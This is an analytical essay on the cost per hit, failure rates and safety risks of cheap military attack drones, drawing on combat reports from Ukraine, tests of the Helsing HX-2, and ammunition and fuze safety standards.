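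The cost of each hit depends on how many weapons fail on their own as well as how many the enemy shoots down. Horowitz and Kahn write that a Shahed will hit its target unless somebody shoots it down, and that defenders in Ukraine can often stop up to 80 percent of a barrage. At $35,000 per Shahed, if 20 percent get through, the attacker spends $175,000 for each one that arrives. A single American air-to-surface standoff missile can cost up to $2 million, although it also does much more damage. If 30 percent of the Shaheds also failed because of their own faults, only 14 percent would arrive, and each arrival would cost $250,000.

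The attacker also gets less from drones that fail by themselves. Defenders use up ammunition when they shoot a drone down, but not when it crashes soon after launch. The two kinds of loss are therefore not interchangeable in a campaign meant to exhaust the enemy's air defenses, although step 2 assumes they are. The precise-mass argument is most persuasive for a fairly reliable drone that many defenders are shooting at.

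### Crews and surprise

Launching a drone uses an operator's time as well as the drone. Burke cites an estimate of about five weeks to train an FPV operator, who can fly only one drone at a time. Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre also hunt Ukrainian drone crews, according to RUSI, a London defense institute. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* calls human attention the limiting factor on using drones in large numbers and proposes that one person control many drones.

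If each launch costs an extra amount *k* in crew time, transport and risk, the cost per hit becomes (*c* + *k*) / *p*. With an invented *k* of $500, a hit costs $7,500 with the basic $1,000 drone and $3,200 with the improved one. The extra cost makes more difference to the case for improving the $200 drone. The $100 module now adds only a seventh to the full cost of a launch, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20 percent to 23 percent, instead of the 30 percent needed when *k* was left out. When drones are very cheap, the crew can account for most of the cost of a launch, and every failed flight wastes the crew's time as well as the drone.

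Davis points out that a Javelin gunner has to fire from the open, and the dust and heat of the launch give away the position, while drone crews usually work from trenches or buildings. Each drone launch may therefore be safer than a missile launch. But a crew with a 20 percent hit rate needs about five launches per hit, while a crew with a 50 percent hit rate needs about two.

The simple formula also assumes that every launch is equally likely to hit. After a near miss, soldiers take cover, move their vehicle or switch on a jammer. If the first miss halves the hit rate of every later launch, the basic drone needs an average of nine launches per hit (one, plus an 80 percent chance of needing ten more), at a cost of $9,000. The improved drone needs three, at a cost of $3,300. Each of its hits then costs 37 percent as much as the basic drone's, compared with 44 percent when a miss doesn't warn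 the target, so losing surprise makes reliability more valuable.

Sometimes a warning does little to protect the target. Davis calculates that one FPV operator could attack an approaching M1A2 tank six times before the tank came close enough to fire back. If each attack had a 20 percent chance of hitting, the operator would have a 74 percent chance of hitting the tank at least once.

### When drones fail together

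That calculation holds only if the drones fail independently, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. If ten such drones each miss 80 percent of the time, the chance that all ten miss is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance of at least one hit is about 89 percent.

Now suppose that the ten drones share a fault that disables all of them on 30 percent of missions. To keep the average hit rate at 20 percent, each drone has to hit about 29 percent of the time on the other 70 percent of missions. The chance of at least one hit is then

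0.7 × (1 − 0.714^10) ≈ 0.68

or 68 percent. It can never exceed 70 percent, because on three missions in ten no number of drones helps.

| Drones launched together (invented figures) | Chance of at least one hit if failures are independent | Chance of at least one hit with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 89% | 68% |
| 20 | 99% | Just under 70% |

Ten drones average two hits in both cases, so the cost per hit is $5,000 either way. A buyer who looks only at the average hit rate cannot see the fault. To find it, the army has to record which drones flew together, in what conditions, and whether they failed in clusters.

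Software is an obvious source of shared faults, because every copy of a program contains the same errors. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for CNAS, describes such a fault in the F-22, a very expensive fighter. On the F-22's first deployment to the Pacific, the onboard computers of eight jets shut down as they crossed the international date line. Backup aircraft were no help, because all eight had the same software and crossed the same line. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at these lower rates, a program of a million lines would contain 100 to 500 errors.

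Training data is another source of shared errors in target-recognition software. A neural network learns from example images, and every drone that carries a copy of the network has the same gaps. If the examples show trucks only in summer, every copy may fail to recognize them in snow. Burke mentions a similar difficulty in Ukraine, where crews fit improvised anti-drone canopies that change the shape of their vehicles, and both armies use similar equipment. Such errors can be hard for people to anticipate. Scharre describes image classifiers that labeled patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

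Jamming makes drones fail together even when none of them is defective. If ten drones use the same radio band or satellite signals, one jammer can cut off all ten. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single event disables systems that look independent. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a tsunami in 2011 knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators because they stood on low ground.

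Terminal guidance, such as the Ukrainian TFL-1 that Horowitz and colleagues describe, reduces this weakness. But the swarm may then depend on one piece of homing software instead of one radio band. An enemy who discovers a flaw in that software can also trigger it deliberately, with a decoy or a painted pattern. The 30 percent in the example would then rise as the enemy learned.

Using more than one model of drone reduces the risk from a shared fault. If five of the ten drones were a different model with its own, unrelated 30 percent fault, the chance of at least one hit would rise from 68 percent to about 81 percent. But each model needs its own spare parts and perhaps its own training, and Burke warns the US Army against buying dozens of incompatible types. Two models may also fail together if they share a navigation chip or a recognition program.

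Scharre sees human variety as a safeguard against mass failure, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. His own evidence suggests this safeguard has a limit, since people who have learned to accept whatever a machine recommends can repeat its mistakes. After a Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, a US Army investigation criticized the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

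### How mistakes add up

Redundancy does not undo a mistaken attack. If 1 percent of launches end in a mistaken attack (again an invented figure), an army should expect one in 100 launches and 100 in 10,000. To keep the expected total at one when it launches 10,000 drones instead of 100, the army must cut the rate to 0.01 percent, making each drone a hundred times less likely to attack the wrong target.

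Each additional drone sent at a target adds less to the chance of a hit than the one before, but it adds the same amount to the expected number of mistaken attacks. Sending 20 drones at a tank instead of ten raises the chance of a hit from 89 percent to 99 percent, if failures are independent, and doubles the expected number of mistaken attacks from 0.1 to 0.2. A crew can avoid much of the added risk by launching one drone at a time and stopping after the first hit, but an army trying to overwhelm air defenses has to launch many at once.

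The Patriot air-defense system shows that a weapon with a very low error rate can still kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, nine days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The system had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. In the F/A-18 case, interference created a false missile track, and an operator brought the battery to readiness while it was in automatic-fire mode.

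Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But 60 batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Defense Science Board task force estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft. Per possible encounter, the error rate was around one in a million or lower. Both figures are correct, so anyone who states an acceptable rate has to say whether it applies to each shot or to each opportunity for a mistake.

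Scharre argues that if tests showed an autonomous weapon had a one in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side, officials might reasonably think it safe. Over millions of encounters with friendly forces, it could still do so hundreds of times.

A drone that searches for its own targets can examine many objects in a single flight. If it examines 50 and has a 0.02 percent chance of wrongly attacking each one, its chance of a mistaken attack per launch is about 1 percent, and a longer search would raise it. Scharre compares two anti-radar weapons that could use the same seeker. The HARM missile flies toward a known or suspected radar for about four and a half minutes, whereas the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has over 30 times as long to come across something it misidentifies.

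Expendability limits the damage each weapon can do. A Harpy destroys itself on its target, so it can attack at most one wrong object, while a reusable drone with several missiles could attack several. A commander who hears of the first mistake can also stop launching more. But Scharre argues that an army should add up the damage that all the weapons of a type could do if they failed together. If a thousand single-use drones are already in the air with the same fault, each one could attack a wrong object.

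A shared fault can also hide such a danger. Suppose an army launches 100 drones a day, and on one day in 100 some unusual condition makes all of them attack the wrong things. The average rate of mistaken attack is still 1 percent, but the army sees 99 days without a mistake and then 100 mistakes in one day. Launching in smaller waves, and checking the results of each before sending the next, would limit the loss to one wave. This works only if somebody can see the results quickly, and it gives up some of the advantage of attacking all at once.

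Estimates of very rare failures also deserve suspicion. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 per flight, while its managers estimated it at about one in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were much closer to the true rate. An army that claims a 0.01 percent error rate for its drones could be as wrong as the managers were. Proving such a low rate takes very many trials.

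Very low accident rates are possible with enough effort. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety program called SUBSAFE, covering design, materials, construction and testing, and by 2003 had never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre thinks armies could not apply such rigor to all autonomous weapons. It would be especially hard to apply to drones that are cheap because their makers leave things out.

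CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from a US research organization, rates the risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire from the commonly feared dangers of military AI as low, partly because armies use weapons within a larger process for deciding on and applying force. This is a reasonable correction to scenarios in which software acts alone. Scharre's central fear, that a whole fleet could attack its own side, also rests on reasoning and on accidents with other machines rather than on any case involving autonomous drones. But CNA's low rating depends on that larger process, and a brigade that launches hundreds of drones may not be able to check each target the way a headquarters can when it reviews a few missile strikes a day.

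### Comparing harm per target

A defender of precise mass can object that counting mistakes per launch, or in total, is unfair. Armies launch weapons to achieve military results, so the proper measure is the harm done per result. If drones replace artillery or missiles, the comparison should also include the harm those weapons would have done.

The first measure, mistaken attacks per hit, is the rate of mistaken attacks divided by the hit rate. With a 1 percent rate of mistaken attacks and a 20 percent hit rate, an army makes five mistaken attacks for every 100 hits. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 50 percent and the rate of mistaken attacks stays the same, the figure falls to two. Harm per result is therefore a further reason to make drones reliable, because an army has to launch more of them to do the same job if they often miss.

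Even an unreliable drone can harm fewer bystanders than artillery. Suppose that destroying a target takes 100 shells and that each shell has a 0.1 percent chance of hurting a bystander. Destroying 100 targets would then harm bystanders in ten cases. The basic drone would do so in only five, although each drone is ten times as likely as a shell to cause harm, because each target takes five drones instead of 100 shells. These figures are invented, but they show how a guided weapon can be safer overall because an army fires fewer of them. Refusing to use drones until their error rate was tiny could leave civilians under more shellfire in the meantime.

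The reply holds only to the extent that drones replace other weapons. Davis explains the growth in cheap drones through Jevons's paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal. If drones halve the harm per target but are so cheap that an army attacks four times as many targets, total harm doubles. A drone crew may attack two soldiers on a path whom an artillery commander short of shells might ignore. Ukraine made about four million uncrewed systems in 2025 and was on course for five to six million in 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Some of these replace missing shells, as Burke's account of the ammunition shortage implies, and some must be additional, but nobody has published how many are in each group.

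Replacement can also move the harm to other people. A stray shell usually lands within a few kilometers of the fighting, but a jammed drone can travel much farther. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian sea drone that exploded in a Romanian port after electronic warfare sent it off course. Small drones also endanger friendly aircraft, since squads may launch them without the careful coordination that keeps aircraft, shells and missiles apart. Burke expects that a single collision could force the US Army to rethink its plans for large numbers of drones.

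Causing less harm than artillery is also too low a standard for a buyer who could have a better drone. In the example, the basic drone causes half as much harm per target as shells do. With a $100 module, it causes a fifth as much harm as shells and costs less per hit. The comparison with artillery therefore doesn't justify leaving out the module, even if it can justify using drones.

To make the comparison with real figures, an army would need the rates of hits and mistaken attacks for both its drones and whatever they replaced. It would also have to count how many hits had a military effect, since hitting an abandoned truck has none. The rate of mistaken attacks is missing for the drones, so for now the claim that they do less harm per target is plausible but unproven. Hit rates are easier to find because crews and armies have a strong interest in counting hits.

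## Failure rates of cheap drones in combat

Published hit rates for cheap drones run from about 10 percent in combat in Ukraine to 100 percent in trials in Germany and Portugal. Some of the spread comes from differences in what people count as an attempt. If a crew receives 100 drones, finds that 25 will not start, launches the other 75 and hits with 30, its hit rate is 40 percent of launches but 30 percent of drones received. If commanders also asked for 50 flights that the crew refused because of wind or jamming, the crew hit on 24 percent of the 125 missions requested.

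The definition of "success" varies just as much. A drone can reach its target without exploding, or explode on a tank without disabling it, and a crew may or may not count either as a hit.

### Piloted FPV drones

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives a rare breakdown of failures by cause. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone flew all the way, identified the right target, hit it and exploded. By that definition, 43 percent of sorties succeeded.

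| What happened to the sortie | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | About 10% |

The last row has to cover pilots who missed or flew into trees and power lines, batteries that died in flight, and any drones that soldiers shot down. It is small given that Jajcay also writes that even experienced pilots routinely miss. Some of their misses may be counted in the jamming row. Drones also lose their signal close to the ground, where hills and buildings block it, and a pilot who expects this can only point the drone at the target and hope that inertia carries it there. A miss of this kind could be classed as either pilot error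 or signal loss.

These figures come from one team in one sector, and Jajcay gives percentages without the number of sorties. The jamming figure also partly reflects his commanders' judgment, since they sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. He did not record where the lost drones came down, so the figures cover mission failures but not any harm to bystanders.

The 43 percent also excludes drones that never took off. About a quarter of the drones delivered had a fault that prevented takeoff, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter, and the crew usually found out while preparing to launch. If none of these could have been repaired, about 32 percent of the drones delivered would have ended in a working hit. Software updates fixed some, and the crew stripped many of the others for parts. When Jajcay includes the missions the team had to decline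 because of weather, technical problems or interference, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent.

Ukrainian operators gave CSIS lower figures for its 2025 study of autonomy in Ukraine. They said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually have a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. CSIS did not define success or publish a count of missions with these estimates. Jajcay's team would rank among the skilled pilots if the operators meant the success rate per launch, and between the two groups if they meant the rate per mission requested.

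Jamming is the largest single cause of failure in Jajcay's record. Enemy jammers caused 31 of every 57 failed sorties, or 54 percent, and radio trouble of all kinds caused about 65 percent. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* mentions a briefing to the British Parliament that attributed 75 percent of Ukrainian drone losses to Russian electronic warfare. That figure is not limited to FPV drones.

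CSIS describes two Russian jamming methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot loses control on the final approach. Larger transmitters with their own generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Cheap parts in the drones make both methods more effective. The FPV drones that Jajcay flew used unencrypted analog signals on a few frequencies. As many as a dozen teams might compete for these, and a crew could wait half an hour for a free channel.

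A fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone can replace the radio and cannot be jammed, but Jajcay reports that ten kilometers of it roughly doubles the drone's price. If an improvement must raise the hit rate by a larger proportion than the price, the cable would have had to lift his team's hit rate from 43 percent to above 86 percent. Removing every loss to jamming and interference would have raised it to 80 percent at most, and cables also snag. A crew that hits 15 percent of the time would need the cable to raise its hit rate to only a little over 30 percent. The cable may also be worth almost any price when jamming grounds every radio-controlled drone.

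Physical defenses make it harder to tell whether a hit disabled its target. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*, an account of a report by the London institute, netting, spaced bar armor and padding are now ubiquitous on Russian vehicles and positions. An FPV drone that explodes against a net may look like a success on video but leave the vehicle running.

Each of Jajcay's sorties used about $500 in materials, or roughly $1,160 per successful hit. Most of those hits were on targets that a mortar or a reusable bomber drone had already struck with munitions costing less than $100 each. FPV drones did something no other weapon could do in fewer than 10% of missions, so each of those successes cost more than $5,000.

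Official totals are not enough to calculate a hit rate. Ukraine's defense minister announced 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is about 20 percent of the roughly four million uncrewed systems Ukraine made that year, but those systems include scout drones that never attack, and the strikes include those by bomber drones, which can return and strike again.

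### What terminal guidance adds

Terminal guidance is meant to prevent the most common failure in Jajcay's record, the loss of the radio link before impact. CSIS describes how crews use the VGI-9, one of the most widespread systems. The pilot flies the drone to the target area manually. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. Once the drone locks onto its target, the software steers, but the pilot can still adjust the drone's course toward a weaker part of the vehicle as long as the link works.

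A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses several programs to guide a drone over the last stretch of its flight to the target. One tracks the target's movement in the video, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100 and fits most common FPV drones.

The software normally guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. If a portable jammer covers 300 meters around a tank, a pilot who locks on from 500 meters no longer needs the link when the drone enters the jammed zone.

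CSIS estimates that this raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS says several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed the figures were correct, but it cites no trial or mission records for them. Some of these interviewees may have had such systems to sell.

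CSIS's figures are also hard to reconcile. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. A rise from 10 percent to the same level would be seven- or eightfold. CSIS also says that crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which implies a starting success rate of about 12 percent. The estimates are best treated as a rough description of a large improvement.

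Reported success rates also depend on what counts as success. Crews expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", which usually means hitting the tank somewhere, though not necessarily where it is weakest. Guidance also doesn't prevent warhead failures. In Jajcay's record, about 10 of every 53 drones that hit their target did not explode. With those warheads, even perfect guidance would have produced an explosion on target in at most 81 percent of sorties, and a 75 percent success rate would have required more than nine in ten sorties to reach the target. Either CSIS's interviewees had better warheads or some of them counted drones that reached the target as successes even if they didn't explode.

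UNITED24 Media, citing figures from Forces News, reports that AI-assisted targeting can make even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. For a pilot who already hits 30 to 50 percent of the time, a rise to 70 or 80 percent would be closer to a doubling than a quadrupling, so much of the benefit probably comes from replacing pilot skill.

Adding a $100 module to a $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time lowers the cost per hit if the hit rate rises above 18 percent, so armies would be right to buy it even if CSIS is badly wrong about the size of the improvement.

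The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was much more cautious than the CSIS study published a few months earlier. It found that neither side was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said its performance on front-line drones was mediocre. Guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, and the software had trouble homing in on moving targets.

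The same manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters. If a jammer covers the last 300 meters, the pilot has less than 200 meters, or about seven seconds at 100 kilometers an hour, to find the target and lock on. Makers whom CSIS interviewed claimed far better performance. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, reportedly detects and locks on to targets from one kilometer and hits vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometers an hour. Better cameras may explain part of the difference, since installing guidance can mean replacing an analog camera with a digital one.

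The software can lose its target even after locking on. Video from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3, a one-way attack drone with an automatic lock, diverting from an armored vehicle at the last moment and striking a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War does not explain why. In general, a tracker searches each new frame for whatever best matches the target in the previous one, so dust, shadow or a change of angle can make a nearby object the better match. Fog, snow, darkness, camouflage and decoys also make tracking harder, and CSIS reports that developers have to keep retraining their software as the enemy changes its methods.

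The software also cannot guide a drone to a target if the link fails before the pilot has chosen one. A Ukrainian drone company's chief executive complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of beside likely targets. Some drones then lost contact soon after launch, before they had a target. Cruise mode helps only if the link returns once the drone has crossed the jammed area.

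The institute's verdict on scale soon became outdated. In 2024, only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered had AI guidance. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range FPV drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that strike supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front got it in 2026, and from that spring they hit Russian convoys persistently. Axe thinks the jamming problem that Jajcay described is largely solved.

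Rapid adoption is evidence that crews find the software useful, but neither adoption nor individual successes establish a hit rate. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, for example, quotes a pilot who struck what looked like a tank 20 kilometers away and said he could not have reached it without guidance. The 70 to 80 percent figure is still an estimate from interviews, though it has much more circumstantial support than it had in 2025.

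### The Helsing HX-2

The HX-2 is a 12-kilogram attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometers, made by the German company Helsing. It was supposed to do more by itself than an FPV drone with an added module. Germany pays for the drones Helsing sends to Ukraine. The first were about 2,000 HF-1s, an earlier plywood model.

In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German Defense Ministry presentation from November 2025. According to Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026), which summarizes the report, only 25 percent of Helsing's HX-2 drones launched successfully in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Three people blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. The presentation also listed guidance on the way to the target, visual target acquisition and terminal guidance as AI functions the drones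 were supposed to have, but not all of them were installed. Sources told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the drones off from their operators, the problem those functions were meant to solve.

The German newspaper Welt then reported on a separate Ukrainian document, in which the HX-2 had hit its target in five of 14 cases. According to Militarnyi, most of the failures had technical causes, including unstable video, limited target acquisition and stiff touch controls, and had little to do with Russian air defenses. Defence24 adds that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators lost drones because they had to fly dangerously close to identify a target. It blames Russian jamming for the low hit rate, but the two accounts may overlap, since jamming can make video unstable.

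The reports do not establish that the 14 cases were all successful launches by drones like those in the 25 percent figure, so multiplying the two results, which gives 9 percent, is not a reliable way to estimate the share of HX-2s that hit anything. The sample is also very small, and five hits in 14 flights are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent.

Helsing denied much of this. The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders* reports that the company told Bloomberg it did not know of the presentation and disputed the high rate of launch failures. A spokesperson called the document "unapproved and unverified". The German ministry said that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation. Helsing (2026) said that Ukraine had approved the HX-2 for front-line use, that more than six units had asked for it, and that the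 unit behind the tests wanted over 1,000 more. The company said it was delivering several hundred a month. Its statement included no launch or hit rate from the front and did not address the missing AI functions. According to Defence24, officials and company representatives argued that the five hits in 14 came from an earlier configuration.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes an HX-2 drone that was still unreliable when a reporter joined its Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk in March. On the first attempt, the motor did not start because of a fault in the connection to the ground station. The drone took off on the second, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew had to abort. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, when the reporter was not present. By then the software could pick out possible targets for the pilot to confirm, but the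 commander said it could not tell whether a vehicle had already been destroyed.

Later figures are much better.

| Setting | Reported result | What counted as an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 of 17 hit | A launch |
| Ukrainian front, 14th Regiment, 2025 | 25% launched | An attempted launch |
| Ukrainian front, Ukrainian document | 5 of 14 hit | A "case" or deployment |
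| Lithuania, April and May 2026 | 15 of 17 hit, 2 near misses | An engagement |
| Ukrainian front, 59th Brigade | About 80% hit | A launched drone |
| Portugal, September and October 2026 | "100%" | Not stated |

The Munster result comes from leaked test data reported by UNITED24 Media. In Lithuania, American and British soldiers flew the drones under active jamming during a US Army exercise, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave the 80 percent figure in a Ukrainian state media video, which DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes. Helsing itself gave Rozouvan the Portugal result, reported in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026).

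Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between five hits in 14 and 15 in 17. If the true hit rate had been the same in both places, a difference this large in Lithuania's favor would occur about one time in 300. Helsing may have fixed the drone in the meantime. The soldiers in Lithuania also flew on a training ground, where nobody was shooting at them or hunting the launch crew.

Different counting methods could explain some of the rest. A tally of engagements includes only drones that attacked something, and a tally of launched drones includes only those that left the catapult. A drone that launches only a quarter of the time could therefore score 100 percent in the first tally and 80 percent in the second. The Lithuanian result is good evidence that an HX-2 in the air could find and hit targets under jamming by the spring of 2026, but it is little evidence of how reliably the catapult launches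 the drone.

Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question in late April about the current hit rate. In October 2026, an industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the drone over the past year and that demand was growing near Donetsk, where Starlink jamming kept other drones from reaching their targets. The results of those missions would be more than enough to settle the argument over the drone's performance if Ukraine or Helsing published them.

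### Getting past air defenses

Slower fixed-wing drones give defenders more time to shoot, and the available figures for them mostly measure the defense. Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week from October 29 to November 4, 2026, and said its forces stopped 7,225 of them, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). Some of the remaining 9 percent or so must have missed. The defenders' count could be wrong in either direction, because they may claim drones that crashed without their help, and the total leaves out drones they never noticed.

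Ukraine's own long-range drones do about as badly against the best-defended Russian sites. Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers that about ten drones typically get through from a salvo of 100 to 150, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that gets through. These figures don't represent the whole campaign, because Russia cannot defend every site and Ukraine has become better at choosing weakly defended ones. Planners also favor targets full of fuel or other flammable material, where a few drones can start a large fire.

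These numbers combine drones that defenders shot down with drones that got lost or broke down. An engineer trying to improve the weapon would need to separate them, since better navigation will not keep a drone from being shot down. The combined figure is enough for a planner deciding how many to launch.

There is even less evidence about American drones. Espreso's summary of the Bloomberg report mentions that Anduril's Altius struggled in Ukraine early in the war, when most drones had hit rates as low as 10 percent. That figure is for drones in general, not the Altius specifically. US forces launched LUCAS drones at Iran in 2026, which shows that the weapon was ready for use but not how many reached their targets.

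### What users put up with

FPV crews tolerate high failure rates. Jajcay's team kept flying even though a quarter of its drones arrived broken and fewer than half of its sorties ended with a drone hitting its target and detonating. A drone that fails on the workbench takes some of the crew's time but leaves spare parts. Jajcay points out that the commanders who ordered the flights were not paying for the drones.

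About three-quarters of the FPV drones could take off, compared with a quarter of the HX-2s in the 14th Regiment's tests. A buyer would object to such a large difference in so basic a task at any price, so Ukraine's reported pause in HX-2 orders is weak evidence that users demand more from a more expensive drone.

Price better explains the complaints about hits. Five in 14 is 36 percent, which is not distinguishable from Jajcay's 43 percent in so small a sample. Ukrainian critics had already called the HF-1 too expensive for what it achieved, and about 40 percent of the HF-1s delivered were still in storage in November 2025. The HX-2's buyers were also paying for AI functions that were partly missing, so they could reasonably object to a hit rate they accepted from an improvised quadcopter.

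Even so, price alone does not explain how several users judged drones. Jajcay advises NATO armies against buying FPV drones at $500 a sortie, because mortars do most of the same work for less and sophisticated munitions do the rest more reliably. The US Marine Corps chose two attack drones that cost much more than ordinary FPV quadcopters, and an analysis in Small Wars Journal attributes the choice partly to differences in logistics and in the operations Marines expect to conduct. Some Ukrainian operators resisted fiber-optic drones, which are immune to jamming, because they are harder to fly. Ukraine accepts losing more than nine in ten of the long-range drones it sends against some targets, at up to $80,000 each, if those that arrive do enough damage.

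The prospect of improvement also made users and buyers more willing to tolerate failures. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a senior sergeant in the unit that DW visited, said the HF-1 performed poorly at first, but Helsing responded to criticism and the drone went on to hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk. He wanted to keep using the HX-2 despite the failed start and the aborted flight. Germany accepted a similar risk, but with more protection. The Insider's *Germany plans to buy €536 worth of kamikaze drones* reports that the country planned to spend €536 million on attack drones from Helsing and its competitor Stark Defence. The contracts tied the purchases to strict performance targets, according to Defence24.

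## What follows from treating drones as munitions

The US military's argument for accepting unreliable drones is that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes", as the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) puts it. The memorandum made small drones consumables and exempted them, with few exceptions, from airworthiness requirements. But ammunition has safety rules too, and some are very strict.

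### Certifying aircraft and accepting ammunition

Before a military aircraft enters service, engineers review its structure, engine, controls and software, and certify the design as safe to fly within stated limits of speed, weight and weather. Maintainers then record each airframe's flying hours, inspections and replaced parts. If one aircraft develops a crack after 3,000 hours, they can find every other aircraft with similar hours. This effort makes sense for a machine that flies for decades with people aboard or underneath.

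Armies cannot fully test every shell before use, because the only complete test of a shell destroys it. Factories instead make ammunition in lots, each produced with the same materials and equipment, and inspectors fire a sample from each lot. If too many rounds fail, the army rejects the lot. The army also does surveillance testing, firing further samples over the years to see how the stock is aging.

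Suppose inspectors fire 50 rounds and accept the lot only if all of them work (real sampling plans vary). A lot with 5 percent duds would pass about 8 percent of the time, since 0.95^50 is about 0.08. A lot with 1 percent duds would pass about 61 percent of the time. Lot testing therefore catches most bad lots but doesn't reliably distinguish good lots from very good ones.

Even such a coarse test would improve the screening of some cheap drones. About a quarter of the FPV drones delivered to Jajcay's team in Ukraine could not take off. An inspector who tried 20 from such a delivery would expect five failures and have a 99.7 percent chance of seeing at least one. An army that treated these drones as ammunition would have sent them back.

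### The safety standard for fuzes

Lot testing cannot show that a weapon is safe to handle. If one fuze in 1,000 would explode in the hands of its crew, the lot would still pass the 50-round test 95 percent of the time. The US military therefore controls this danger mainly through the design of the fuze, the part that keeps the warhead from exploding until the right moment. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* sets limits for each phase between the factory and "safe separation", the point at which the weapon is too far away to endanger the people who launched it.

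| Phase | What the fuze must prevent | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence | Arming or exploding | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the tube (tube-launched weapons only) | Arming | 1 in 10,000 |
| Before leaving the tube (tube-launched weapons only) | Exploding | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From the start of arming, or leaving the tube, to safe separation | Arming | 1 in 1,000 |
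| From the start of arming, or leaving the tube, to safe separation | Exploding | As low as practical |

These are the limits in revision E. The current edition is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

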